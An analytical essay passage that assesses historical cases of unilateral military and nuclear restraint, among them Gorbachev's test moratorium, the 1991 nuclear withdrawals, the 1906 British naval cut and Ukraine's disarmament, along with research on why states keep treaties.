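Mikhail Gorbachev took office in March 1985, and in June he wrote to President Reagan proposing that both countries stop testing nuclear weapons. At the end of July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop on its own from 6 August until the new year, and for longer if the United States joined in. The United States did not, but Gorbachev kept extending the moratorium. It lasted 19 months, until February 1987, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

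Reagan said that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would prevent the United States from catching up. Some American officials believed that Moscow had conducted an unusually large number of tests just before the deadline. The United States had been modernising its nuclear forces since 1981, while the Soviet effort had slowed, with only one new strategic missile programme begun in the whole decade. If the Americans were right, Gorbachev had given up little. That reasoning fits the original five-month pause better than the 14 months that followed, when Soviet weapons designers would presumably have had new work to test.

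The administration had other grounds for suspicion. Officials remembered how abruptly Khrushchev had ended an earlier moratorium in 1961. Some thought Gorbachev's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence plan. A Soviet document from 1986 suggests they had reason to, since it describes how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons. It did not help that Gorbachev told Reagan about the offer privately only a day before he announced it publicly. Before Gorbachev could speak, the White House hurried to publicise an invitation for Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada, which the Soviet news agency dismissed as a distraction.

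The moratorium failed if it is judged as an attempt to obtain a joint halt. The United States ignored it rather than exploited it, because it would almost certainly have carried out its tests anyway. Bunn and Holloway leave the moratorium out of their list of seven Cold War attempts. Adding it as a failure would lower the share that drew a response from six in seven to six in eight.

The case for calling the moratorium a partial success rests on what came later. Between July 1986 and July 1987, American and Soviet experts met six times in Geneva to discuss testing. In 1988 the two sides visited each other's test sites and held a Joint Verification Experiment to try out methods of measuring explosions. Two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions had gone unratified, largely because Washington doubted that it could check Soviet compliance. They came into force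 in December 1990. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped to revive the subject and so laid the groundwork for these steps.

It may have, but Reagan had proposed reciprocal visits to test sites in September 1984, ten months before Gorbachev's announcement. The Americans had wanted verification all along, and they might have got it without the moratorium. The political scientist Alan Collins claims that Soviet persistence despite American refusal began to break down Western distrust. This is plausible but hard to test, because Gorbachev was doing much else in those years to change Western opinion.

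### The withdrawals of 1991

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within days, but it left US officials worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. They worried most about the smaller weapons, such as artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles, because these were scattered across republics that might soon become independent.

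President Bush responded on 27 September by announcing measures that he would carry out whatever Moscow did. The United States would destroy its ground-launched shorter-range nuclear weapons, remove others from surface ships and attack submarines, take its strategic bombers off alert and cancel several missile programmes. According to Bunn and Holloway, more than 3,000 warheads were to be dismantled and more than 1,000 stored. Some of this was easy to give up, because the federal deficit was about $200 billion and parts of the Navy already wanted nuclear cruise missiles off their surface ships. But the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, and his staff considered some of the weapons essential for reassuring allies.

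Gorbachev answered eight days later and in some respects went further. His measures covered more than 10,000 weapons. He also took about 500 long-range missiles off alert and announced a new one-year halt to nuclear testing. Several of his advisers doubted that Bush was sincere. A Soviet official calculated soon afterwards that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles, which mattered to a government that was running out of money. Bush and Yeltsin each announced further measures in January 1992.

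Bush's initiative drew the quickest and largest response of the three. But the Soviet Union had begun withdrawing weapons from its outlying republics before Bush spoke, so a strict count of reciprocated restraint would leave out whatever it was going to remove anyway. Historians can't easily separate those removals from the ones Bush prompted, because fear of the Soviet Union's disintegration drove both the earlier withdrawals and his offer.

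Nobody verified the cuts, and the two sides had not agreed on inspections or a common standard for what a withdrawal involved. In *Lopsided Arms Control*, Rose Gottemoeller (2000) illustrates the result with a conversation she had in Moscow after leaving a senior post in the American government. A Russian navy man told her that the fleet had taken the warheads off its ships but still required the ships to be ready for them and judged captains on how well their crews could handle nuclear weapons. When she said that the United States had dropped such training, he did not believe her.

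One conversation is weak evidence about a whole navy, but without inspections outsiders had little better evidence. The score also depends on which American aim one measures. Bush wanted Soviet weapons out of unstable places, and the withdrawals largely achieved that. Gottemoeller says the United States also wanted to end the nuclear capability of Russia's smaller naval forces, and the initiative fell short of that aim. The reductions in shorter-range weapons never became legally binding, and no treaty limits those weapons today.

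### Scores at one, five and twenty years

The table scores each initiative from the date the restraint was announced or, for the moratorium, took effect. It uses what historians know now, which is often more than anyone knew at the time. "Rival gain" means any lead that opened up because one side held back, even if the rival only did what it would have done anyway.

| Initiative and date of scoring | Reciprocation | Rival gain | Harm to the restrainer |
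|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1970 | None yet, though Soviet diplomats hint at a treaty | None known | None known |
| Biological weapons, 1974 | A signed ban, which Moscow is secretly breaking | A Soviet lead is opening | None known |
| Biological weapons, 1989 | The same | A large Soviet lead | Exposure to that lead, but no known loss |
| Test moratorium, 1986 | None | The United States tests while the Soviet Union does not | Some tests forgone |
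| Test moratorium, 1990 | No joint halt, but joint work on verification | More than 20 American tests during the pause | None known to have lasted |
| Test moratorium, 2005 | Neither side tests any longer, after later moratoria | None known to have lasted | None known |
| 1991 initiatives, 1992 | Yes, and within eight days | None known | None known, and some savings |
| 1991 initiatives, 1996 | Yes, but unverified | Unclear | None known |
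| 1991 initiatives, 2011 | In part, with no binding limit | Possible, if Russia kept more capability | None known |

If success means that the rival matched the restraint within a year, the 1991 initiatives pass and the other two cases fail. If it means that a binding agreement to give up the same thing followed within five years, only the biological case passes, even though the Soviet Union broke that agreement on a huge scale. Both rules give a success rate of one in three, but the successful case is different.

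A third rule could judge each initiative by whether the rival had given up the weapon or activity twenty years later. The test moratorium then becomes the clearest success, the biological case fails, and the 1991 withdrawals pass in part. All three pass if the only requirement is that the side that held back suffered no lasting harm that historians can identify. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because both superpowers still had thousands of nuclear weapons and neither had given up anything it needed to survive.

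Judging an initiative over a long period allows slow effects to appear, but it also gives other causes time to act. By 2005 neither Washington nor Moscow had tested a nuclear weapon for more than a decade, so Gorbachev's 1985 goal had been met. But by then the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union had broken up. Bidgood and Revill trace the American halt of 1992 to the moratorium that Gorbachev announced in October 1991, which prompted a bill in Congress. Anyone who credits the 1985 moratorium has to argue that without it the later one would not have happened or would not have worked.

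Short periods have the opposite fault. A five-year limit for the moratorium ends in August 1990, four months before the two treaties on underground explosions came into force. A one-year limit for the biological case ends in November 1970, before the United States had begun to destroy its stocks, so only the announcement could be scored.

Scores can also change as people learn more about the period. In November 1970 the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal described the American decision as the "only one item of true disarmament" since the war to have removed weapons from arsenals. A historian writing in 1974 could reasonably have recorded a complete success, since a treaty now existed and the Soviet programme was secret. After the defections, the same five years looked like a failure of reciprocation. Fixing the scoring date in advance does not prevent this. The errors also tend to overstate reciprocation,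 because a government that secretly breaks its word will be recorded as having kept it until someone finds out. Recent cases of apparent reciprocation therefore deserve less confidence than old ones.

### Restraint when development has levelled off

Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral initiatives may be more viable once the development or production of a weapon has levelled off. They base this largely on the contrast between 1985 and 1991. Gorbachev's moratorium came while the United States was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, and Washington refused to join. Six years later both countries had largely finished modernising, and Moscow responded to Bush's initiative almost at once. Since nuclear-armed states are now modernising again, and some are expanding their arsenals, Bidgood and Revill expect fewer states to take up nuclear initiatives until that work slows down.

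The idea makes sense, since a government halfway through building a new weapon has more to lose by stopping. But much else changed between 1985 and 1991. Relations had improved enough for the two countries to jointly condemn Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Bush and Gorbachev had known each other for years, and both governments needed to save money. Comparing two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered. Bidgood and Revill say it is unclear how far the state of weapons development influenced the 1991 initiatives, and their caution about generalising from three cases applies here too.

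An example from their own annex suggests the opposite. Contributor Rabia Akhtar notes that India and Pakistan have each refrained from nuclear testing since 1998 without any binding agreement between them. Those moratoria have lasted through repeated crises, even as both countries rapidly modernised their nuclear forces. But testing is only one part of a nuclear programme, and a country can give it up while still building missiles.

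The biological case fits the idea only for the side that stopped. In 1969 the United States was roughly at a plateau, with proven weapons, a small stock of them and no convincing plan for their use. The Soviet programme had levelled off so far that its own commanders thought of ending it. But a plateau on both sides was not enough for mutual restraint. Within about three years, genetic engineering had given Soviet scientists a reason to start again, and they built a much larger programme than the one that had stalled.

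## Restraint that rivals exploited or ignored

Britain cut its battleship programme in 1906, partly in the hope that other naval powers would slow down too, but Germany sped up. Lists of precedents meant to encourage restraint rarely include this case. Germany's surviving earlier laws, plans and budgets suggest that it would have built most of its new ships whatever Britain did, so the case is weaker evidence than it seems that restraint invites rivals to take advantage.

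### The British naval cut of 1906

HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in February 1906, made all older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. The previous government had recommended starting four large ships of the new kind every year, but the Liberals, who took office in December 1905, wanted to spend less on arms and more on social programmes. In July 1906 Edmund Robertson, a junior minister at the Admiralty, announced that Britain would start three dreadnoughts that year instead of four, two ocean-going destroyers instead of five and eight submarines instead of twelve. These cuts reduced the programme's total cost from £9.3 million to £6.8 million, according to *Navy Estimates, 1906-7* (1906) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. For the following year Robertson promised only two dreadnoughts, with a third if the coming peace conference at The Hague failed to agree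 on reducing armaments.

The conference did fail, and Britain started the third ship, but it still cut its next programme to two. Germany meanwhile passed naval laws in 1906 and 1908. The first added six large cruisers to the planned fleet and allowed bigger battleships. The second shortened the service life of battleships from 25 years to 20 and raised the building rate to four large ships a year until 1911. The table shows how many large ships each country started.

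| Programme year | Britain, as first recommended | Britain, actual | Germany, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907–08 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

In December 1907 Britain had nine of the new ships built or under construction and Germany had four. A year later Britain had ten and Germany had nine, according to Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*. Sondhaus argues that British complacency enabled Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the German Imperial Naval Office, to propose the 1908 law.

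The 1906 law cannot have been a response to the British cut. Tirpitz said in 1901–02 that he intended to introduce another bill, and his office approved the request for six cruisers in February 1905, as the historian Lambi records. The German Reichstag passed the law in the spring of 1906. The British government had the German figures before it announced its own reductions. According to Hansard (1906), Robertson told Parliament in May that the new German programme had raised naval spending for 1906 from £9.9 million to £12.3 million and would bring it to £15.0 million in 1909.

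The 1908 law is harder to judge, because Germany published the bill in November 1907, 16 months after Robertson's announcement. The bill can't have been a reaction to the deepest British cut, the two-ship programme, which the Admiralty proposed a few weeks after the bill was published. But the earlier reductions could have encouraged Tirpitz. German naval spending for 1908–09 was set to reach £17 million, about £2 million more than the 1906 programme had forecast for 1909. The comparison is rough, since Robertson's figures left out pensions, but it shows that Germany was now planning to spend more than it had before the British cut.

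Most of the increase had other causes. *Dreadnought* forced Germany to build larger ships. *Race with No Finish Line*, a study of the naval competition, puts their cost at twice what was expected for the old ones. Tirpitz had also always intended to enlarge the fleet in stages, because asking for everything at once would have alarmed both the Reichstag and Britain. He was already planning another law for 1912, when the building rate would drop to two ships a year.

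German reactions at the time support this. Count Reventlow, a prominent naval commentator, declared within days that the British reductions would not affect Germany's resolve to build as fast as it could. *Naval Disarmament*, a cable printed in a New Zealand newspaper, reported his statement and added that German newspapers mocked Britain for talking of disarmament while building three dreadnoughts. In October, when the Royal Navy moved some ships into reserve, the Manawatu Herald's *The British Navy* (1906) reported that German officers were delighted. Their delight shows that they thought Germany had gained, but it does not show that Germany had changed its plans.

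British restraint ended in 1909 because the Admiralty believed that Germany was secretly building ahead of schedule. Intelligence reports suggested that Germany might have 17 or even 21 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, instead of 13. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the reports had a sound basis. Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts months early, though he said he did so to get a better price. The Admiralty was wrong to infer that the ships would be ready early, because German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to finish a large ship. Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts that year, which brought its four-year total to 16, the same as if it had built four a year. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought-type ships built or under construction and Germany had 26, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race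 between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*.

### How to tell exploited from ignored restraint

Exploited restraint costs the side that held back more than ignored restraint does, because the rival also does something extra. For weapons that one can count, the rival's gain is

what the restrained side gave up + (what the rival did − what it would have done anyway)

A rival exploits restraint only to the extent that it builds more than it would have built otherwise. From 1906 to 1909 Britain started eight large ships instead of twelve. Germany started ten, one more than it would have started at the three a year that Tirpitz was aiming for in 1905. The balance therefore moved against Britain by five ships compared with the earlier programmes. Four of the five came from Britain's own cuts, and the fifth, Germany's extra ship, may have owed more to Tirpitz's long-term plan than to British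 restraint.

A rival's earlier plans are a reasonable guide to what it would have done without the other side's restraint. A law or a signed contract is better evidence than a ministry's request, since ministries often ask for more than they expect to get. Plans also go out of date. Germany would have had to revise its programme after *Dreadnought* even if Britain had built four ships every year, so not every departure from the plan was a response to the British cut.

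A second check is to look at what the rival does when the restraint ends. If Germany had been taking advantage of British weakness, one might expect it to reconsider once Britain ordered eight ships at once. But Germany kept to four a year through 1911 and passed another naval law in 1912. This fits the view that German building followed its own timetable. It doesn't prove that the earlier cut had no effect, since a government might respond to weakness but not to strength.

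Germany showed some interest in slowing down when Britain was threatening to build more. On 18 December 1908 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the German ambassador that Britain planned six ships for the next year but might build fewer if Germany slowed its programme. A week later Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow drew up a plan to start three ships a year instead of four. Tirpitz rejected it as a "humiliation". Grey's offer may not have prompted the plan, since Bülow had wanted a way out of the race since the summer. But Sondhaus describes no such plan during the years when Britain was simply cutting back.

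Dodge's catalogue of arms control failures shows how easily exploited restraint can be confused with ignored restraint. Dodge argues that adversaries build weapons to serve their own political goals, "with minimal regard for U.S. (in)actions", and uses the dreadnought race as an early example. If she is right, adversaries usually ignored American restraint, which neither persuaded them to stop nor caused them to build more. Yet she also claims that Moscow took advantage of American restraint on missile defence, which would have required Soviet planners to pay close attention to what the United States was doing.

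There is some direct evidence that a rival exploited restraint in missile defence. Dodge cites Nikolai Detinov, a senior Soviet arms control official, who said that the American push for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences came as a "pleasant surprise" because it freed money for long-range missiles. The treaty shows that a rival can exploit restraint in one weapon by building more of another, although it bound both sides and so was not a case of unilateral restraint. A researcher who compared only missile defence budgets would miss such a shift. However, the Soviet Union might have built even more missiles if it had needed to overwhelm American defences.

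### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just completed a series of tests, while the United States was about to begin one in the Pacific that it had been preparing for months. The United States went ahead with its series, and Britain also continued testing. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to start. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September and stopped after two more tests in the first days of November. None of the three countries tested again for almost three years.

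The pause meant giving up tests that both superpowers needed to develop lighter warheads for missiles. Together with Britain, they had carried out more than 100 tests in 1958, although many of those were rushed to beat the deadline. The moratorium also qualifies as unilateral restraint, at least after the first year, because no agreement bound anyone to continue. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing and would give notice before doing so. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and had carried out four tests by the end of April 1961.

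Khrushchev ended the pause in nuclear testing during the crisis over Berlin. He told Soviet weapons scientists in July 1961 that tests would resume in the autumn, as the physicist Andrei Sakharov later recalled. The Soviet Union announced the decision on 30 August and tested two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

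The Soviet Union did exploit American restraint, but its gain is easy to overstate. Without a moratorium it would almost certainly have tested during those three years, so some of the explosions of autumn 1961 were probably tests it had postponed. Its clearest advantage was a head start of several months in atmospheric testing, which it gained by finishing its preparations before the United States did. There is no good evidence that Khrushchev accepted the moratorium in 1958 in order to break it in 1961.

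The head start depended on how long the United States needed to resume testing. American military leaders drew that conclusion two years later, when they made their support for the treaty banning atmospheric tests conditional on keeping laboratories and test sites ready. A side that can restart quickly loses less if its rival stops cooperating, but staying ready costs money and may make its restraint look temporary.

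### Carter's halt to plutonium reprocessing

Reprocessing is the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Power companies can turn the plutonium into new fuel, but governments can also make bombs from it, as India showed in 1974. In October 1976 President Ford said that the United States should not go ahead with reprocessing until it could control the risks. On 7 April 1977 President Carter went further and put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely. He also refused federal support for a nearly finished private plant at Barnwell, South Carolina.

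Carter hoped that other countries would rely less on plutonium if the United States did without it. France, Britain and Japan did not follow. France was already reprocessing fuel from modern power reactors at La Hague and later built a much larger plant there. Britain, which had been reprocessing fuel at Windscale since the early 1950s, held a public inquiry in 1977 into an additional plant there, approved it in 1978 and opened it in 1994. Japan had finished building a plant at Tokai before Carter took office. It needed American consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel there, and the Carter administration consented in September 1977.

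All three countries had built reprocessing plants before April 1977, so they mainly ignored the American decision. If anyone exploited it, they most likely did so in the market for reprocessing foreign fuel, since customers in Japan and West Germany helped pay for the new French and British plants. But those customers might have chosen European plants even if Barnwell had opened, because Barnwell was meant mostly for American fuel.

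Carter said at the time that he was not trying to impose his will on countries that already had reprocessing plants. His more important targets were countries that might acquire a plant and then build a bomb. The United States was also pressing South Korea and Taiwan to give up reprocessing, which would have been harder while promoting the technology at home. But that pressure began before Carter's announcement, and both governments depended on American military protection. The American example may have made the demand easier to defend without being the reason they accepted it.

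In 1981 President Reagan lifted Carter's ban on commercial nuclear reprocessing, but no American company opened a commercial plant afterwards. Companies were free to reprocess for most of the time after Carter imposed the ban and chose not to, so the lasting American absence from the industry is poor evidence of what the country lost through his restraint.

### Ukraine and the weapons on its soil

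When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads and a larger number of shorter-range nuclear weapons were in Ukraine. Ukraine had sent the shorter-range weapons to Russia by May 1992. In January 1994 it agreed with Russia and the United States to give up the rest, and in December it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. The last warheads left in 1996.

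Whether Ukraine gave up a working deterrent is disputed, but it is best described as having given up a chance of acquiring one. Moscow kept the launch codes, and Ukraine could not have fired the missiles on its own in 1991. But Ukraine had an advanced missile industry that had built some of the missiles, and by some estimates its engineers could have gained control of the weapons within about 12 to 18 months. It would then have had to maintain warheads that had always depended on Russian facilities, during an economic collapse and against the wishes of Moscow and Washington. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons anyway, because it could not defend itself against Russia without them.

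It's also doubtful that the decision was unilateral, except in the literal sense that Russia, a rival, kept its own arsenal. Ukraine bargained for two years and in return received reactor fuel to compensate for the uranium in the warheads, American money for dismantling the missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum. In the memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They did not promise to defend it, only to seek action by the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if it was attacked with nuclear weapons. The case is closer to a bargain that one party broke than to unconditional restraint, so it is better evidence about relying on a rival's promises than about restraint without them.

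Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. For the nuclear weapons Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union to have prevented this, Ukraine would have had to turn them into a usable arsenal without provoking an attack or ruinous sanctions, and the arsenal would then have had to deter Russia. Both steps are uncertain, and someone who gives each an even chance should conclude that keeping the weapons had a one in four chance of preventing the war. Earlier plans help little in judging this, because there is no known Russian plan from 1994 for invading Ukraine, and a government with different aims can exploit a country's disarmament decades later.

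One smaller gain is easier to trace. In 1999 and 2000 Ukraine handed Russia 11 strategic bombers and about 575 cruise missiles to pay off gas debts. Ukrainian officials say Russia has since fired some of those missiles at Ukraine, without nuclear warheads.

### Libya, Carthage and the Moriori

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons. The case does not meet the definition of unilateral restraint because Libya disarmed in exchange for better relations and an end to sanctions, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. It is also weak evidence of exploitation. Much of Libya's equipment for enriching uranium was still in crates, so it might well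 have had no bomb by 2011 even if it had kept its programme. Western governments might have been more cautious about attacking Libya, though, if it had still had a large chemical arsenal.

Carthage is more clearly not a case of unilateral restraint, because it surrendered its weapons under threat. In 149 BC a Roman army landed in North Africa and demanded the city's arms. The historian Appian, writing some three centuries later, says that the Carthaginians gave up 200,000 sets of armour and 2,000 catapults. The Romans then ordered them to abandon the city and move inland. They refused, made new weapons and held out until 146 BC, when Rome destroyed the city. Appian reports that the Senate had secretly decided to destroy Carthage before making its demands. If so, disarmament did not cause the attack, but Rome clearly hoped it would make victory easier.

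The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, are the clearest case of restraint that a rival exploited. For centuries they had followed a law, attributed to an ancestor named Nunuku, that forbade killing in conflicts. In November and December 1835, about 900 Māori from the Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama groups arrived by ship with guns and began to occupy the land. Some of the younger men at a Moriori council wanted to fight, but the elders insisted on keeping the law, and the council decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The invaders killed about 300 of the perhaps 1,700 Moriori and enslaved the survivors.

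This meets the definition, since the Moriori chose not to fight while their opponents were free to do so. Before the invaders sailed, a Māori who had visited the islands on a European ship reportedly told them that the inhabitants were numerous but did not know how to fight. If that account is accurate, the restraint helped to attract the invasion and also made it easier. The case is extreme because the Moriori gave up the means of protecting their lives and freedom, whereas Britain gave up four battleships that it could order later.

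### Unanswered steps that may still have helped

A rival that does not reciprocate may still change course later, or other people in its country may force it to. In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, as long as others refrained too. The Soviet Union had last tested such a weapon in June 1982. This unilateral restraint was modest, because the Soviet Union already had a working system and the United States was still developing its own. The Reagan administration kept developing a missile it had inherited from the 1970s, and in September 1985 an American fighter used one to destroy a satellite.

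In December 1985 Congress banned further American anti-satellite tests against objects in space unless the Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon of its own. The Air Force cancelled the programme in 1988. Someone judging the Soviet moratorium on such tests in September 1985 would have said that the United States had ignored it, but within months American law made American restraint depend on it. The moratorium was probably not the only reason for the ban, since many members of Congress already feared an arms race in space and the programme was over budget. Still, the wording of the ban shows that Soviet conduct mattered to them.

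The evidence for Russia's more recent missile moratorium is thinner. In February 2019, a day after the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Russia said it would not deploy ground-launched missiles of that kind in any region until the United States did. It later offered mutual inspections. The United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022 and continued to develop and test its own missiles. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich argues in an annex to the UNIDIR study by Bidgood and Revill that the moratorium still slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat.

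The moratorium formally meets the definition, because the treaty's end left the United States free to deploy. But the United States and its allies said that Russia had already deployed a missile that violated the treaty, and Dodge describes years of Russian violations before 2019. If they are right, Russia was promising not to do something it had already done. Stefanovich acknowledges the argument that Russia lacked the industrial capacity to build many such missiles, in which case it gave up little.

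His claim that the moratorium slowed the race needs the same kind of evidence as a claim that a rival exploited it. He would have to show that the United States or its European allies had planned to deploy missiles sooner but delayed because of the Russian offer. He points out that Russia made no deployments of meaningful scale between 2019 and mid-2025, but that does not show how its rivals responded. After three decades under the treaty, Western armies had no such missiles ready to deploy in Europe in 2019, so they would probably have started slowly anyway.

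Another contributor to the annex, Sarah Erickson, describes the United States' 2022 pledge not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. The United Nations General Assembly backed the idea that December, 54 space companies have endorsed it, and in 2025 Italy proposed considering a legally binding version. Wider support could make it more embarrassing for a government to test. But Russia, China and India, the only other countries to have destroyed satellites this way, have not made the same pledge, and most of the governments that have made it had no means of carrying out such tests.

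## Whether the things given up were worth having

A government that owns no anti-satellite missiles gives up nothing by promising not to test one. Much of the restraint that people remember may have involved giving up only a little more, because states and firms choose what to renounce, and it is easiest to renounce what they can do without. Before Nixon gave up biological weapons, his advisers had told him that they had little military value. Bidgood and Revill suspect that governments hold back more readily once a weapon's development has levelled off. If most restraint involves giving up little, we can learn little from its results about what happens when an actor gives up something it badly wants.

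Even a complete list of cases would not answer the objection that most of the things given up had little value. Suppose historians knew of all 50 cases, and the actor gave up something of little value in 45 of them and something valuable in five. If restraint turned out well in 80% of the low-value cases and 20% of the high-value ones, it would have turned out well in 37 of the 50, or 74%. That overall rate would be accurate, but a firm about to give up its main product would have a 20% chance of coming out well.

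### Why states keep their treaties

The most developed version of the objection comes from research on treaties. By the early 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars had found that states generally keep the treaties they sign, although other states rarely punish those that don't. They concluded that most violations come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that better management would help more than penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion, arguing that states comply because most treaties require little more than they would have done anyway.

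They compare the mistake to one made by a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. The two groups make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with little time to rehearse may simply have chosen easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

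Downs and colleagues call the missing measure depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties are harder to enforce, as a simple model shows. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% on each other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts get deeper. If the agreed cut is 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation deters both from cheating. Even a threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Countries that are unwilling to punish each other can therefore sustain only shallow treaties, and they comply with those.

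The American and Soviet agreements of the 1970s fit this account. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those already under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Downs and colleagues make a similar point about the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it. Their judgment covers only the protocol's early years. Governments later expanded it into a complete phase-out of these chemicals, with limits on trade with countries that stayed outside.

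The naval treaty of 1922 was far more ambitious, and states broke it more often. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons each, and an Italian cruiser was 20% heavier than Italy had announced.

The hardest cases for the argument are the agreements that ended the Cold War, which made deep cuts without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the two sides may have given up less than it seems, because the Soviet system whose build-up the agreements appeared to halt was about to disappear. That is a fair point about the START treaty, signed five months before the Soviet Union broke up. It is less convincing for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which eliminated a whole class of weapons while the Soviet Union was still intact.

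In a later study, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs looked for the same pattern in 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no provisions for enforcement or only non-binding arbitration, while ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement under domestic law. The correlation between depth (how much behaviour changed) and enforcement was 0.74, so the agreements that changed behaviour most tended to have the strongest penalties. Downs acknowledges that the measure of depth was crude. It compared behaviour at signing with behaviour years later, so it included changes that would have happened without any agreement.

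If this theory is right, unilateral restraint should usually be shallower still. A state that holds back alone has promised its rivals nothing, so they have no agreement to enforce, and it can resume whenever restraint becomes uncomfortable. The restraint that lasts will tend to be the kind the state barely notices. However, a large change in behaviour does not always mean giving up something valuable. In 1991 the United States withdrew thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons, but its own navy was glad to be rid of some of them.

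### A test using currency controls

Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) tests whether a treaty changes what states do or merely attracts those already inclined to comply, using yearly records for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty commits a member to let people buy foreign currency freely for imports and other current payments. Governments short of foreign currency are often tempted to restrict such payments. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 observations, or 26%. The others did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%.

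The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the roughly four years before they signed the treaty. The Fund encouraged this order by urging members to remove their restrictions first and sign afterwards. Countries that eventually signed had also restricted payments less than the rest long before signing. The treaty's apparent effect of 50 percentage points is therefore unreliable, because the countries that chose to sign already differed from those that did not.

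Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as economic growth, but not directly for a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein tries to detect such hidden differences with a selection model that links three equations. One predicts whether a country will sign, and the other two predict whether it will restrict payments, separately for signatories and non-signatories. If countries that sign despite a low predicted chance of signing also restrict payments less often than predicted, some unmeasured motive probably lies behind both. The model estimates the correlation between these prediction errors and removes the shared part from the treaty's apparent effect.

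For signatories the correlation was −0.53, which is strong evidence of a hidden difference. Von Stein then predicted how a typical non-signatory would behave with and without a signature. Signing made it 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year after lifting restrictions, and made almost no difference after that. In an earlier study, Beth Simmons had estimated the effect at up to 27 points.

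Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. They expect that the governments that sign will mainly be those that mean to comply, but such a government may still face an unforeseen crisis, and it will then try harder to avoid restrictions because it has staked its reputation. Some governments may also lift restrictions early because they plan to sign, in which case part of the change before signing is an effect of the treaty.

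Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in the selection model. It contained a variable marking the years after a country had signed, which already reveals whether the country has signed, so the usual method cannot produce valid estimates. Selection also explained little of the gap between the two studies. When Simmons and Hopkins switched off the correction for hidden differences and left the rest of the model alone, the estimated effect rose by only about four points. Other choices, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restriction, mattered more.

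For their own estimate, they matched between 42 and 47 countries that signed with similar countries that did not, so that both groups had restricted payments equally often in the previous four years. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger argument about method, but their interval is wide, and matching cannot adjust for an unmeasured motive. They used membership of the world trade agreement, openness to foreign capital and democracy as signs of a government's commitment, but these may not capture all of it. Even their estimate accounts for only about half of the original 50-point gap, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ. Both sides agree that countries already inclined to comply are more likely to sign.

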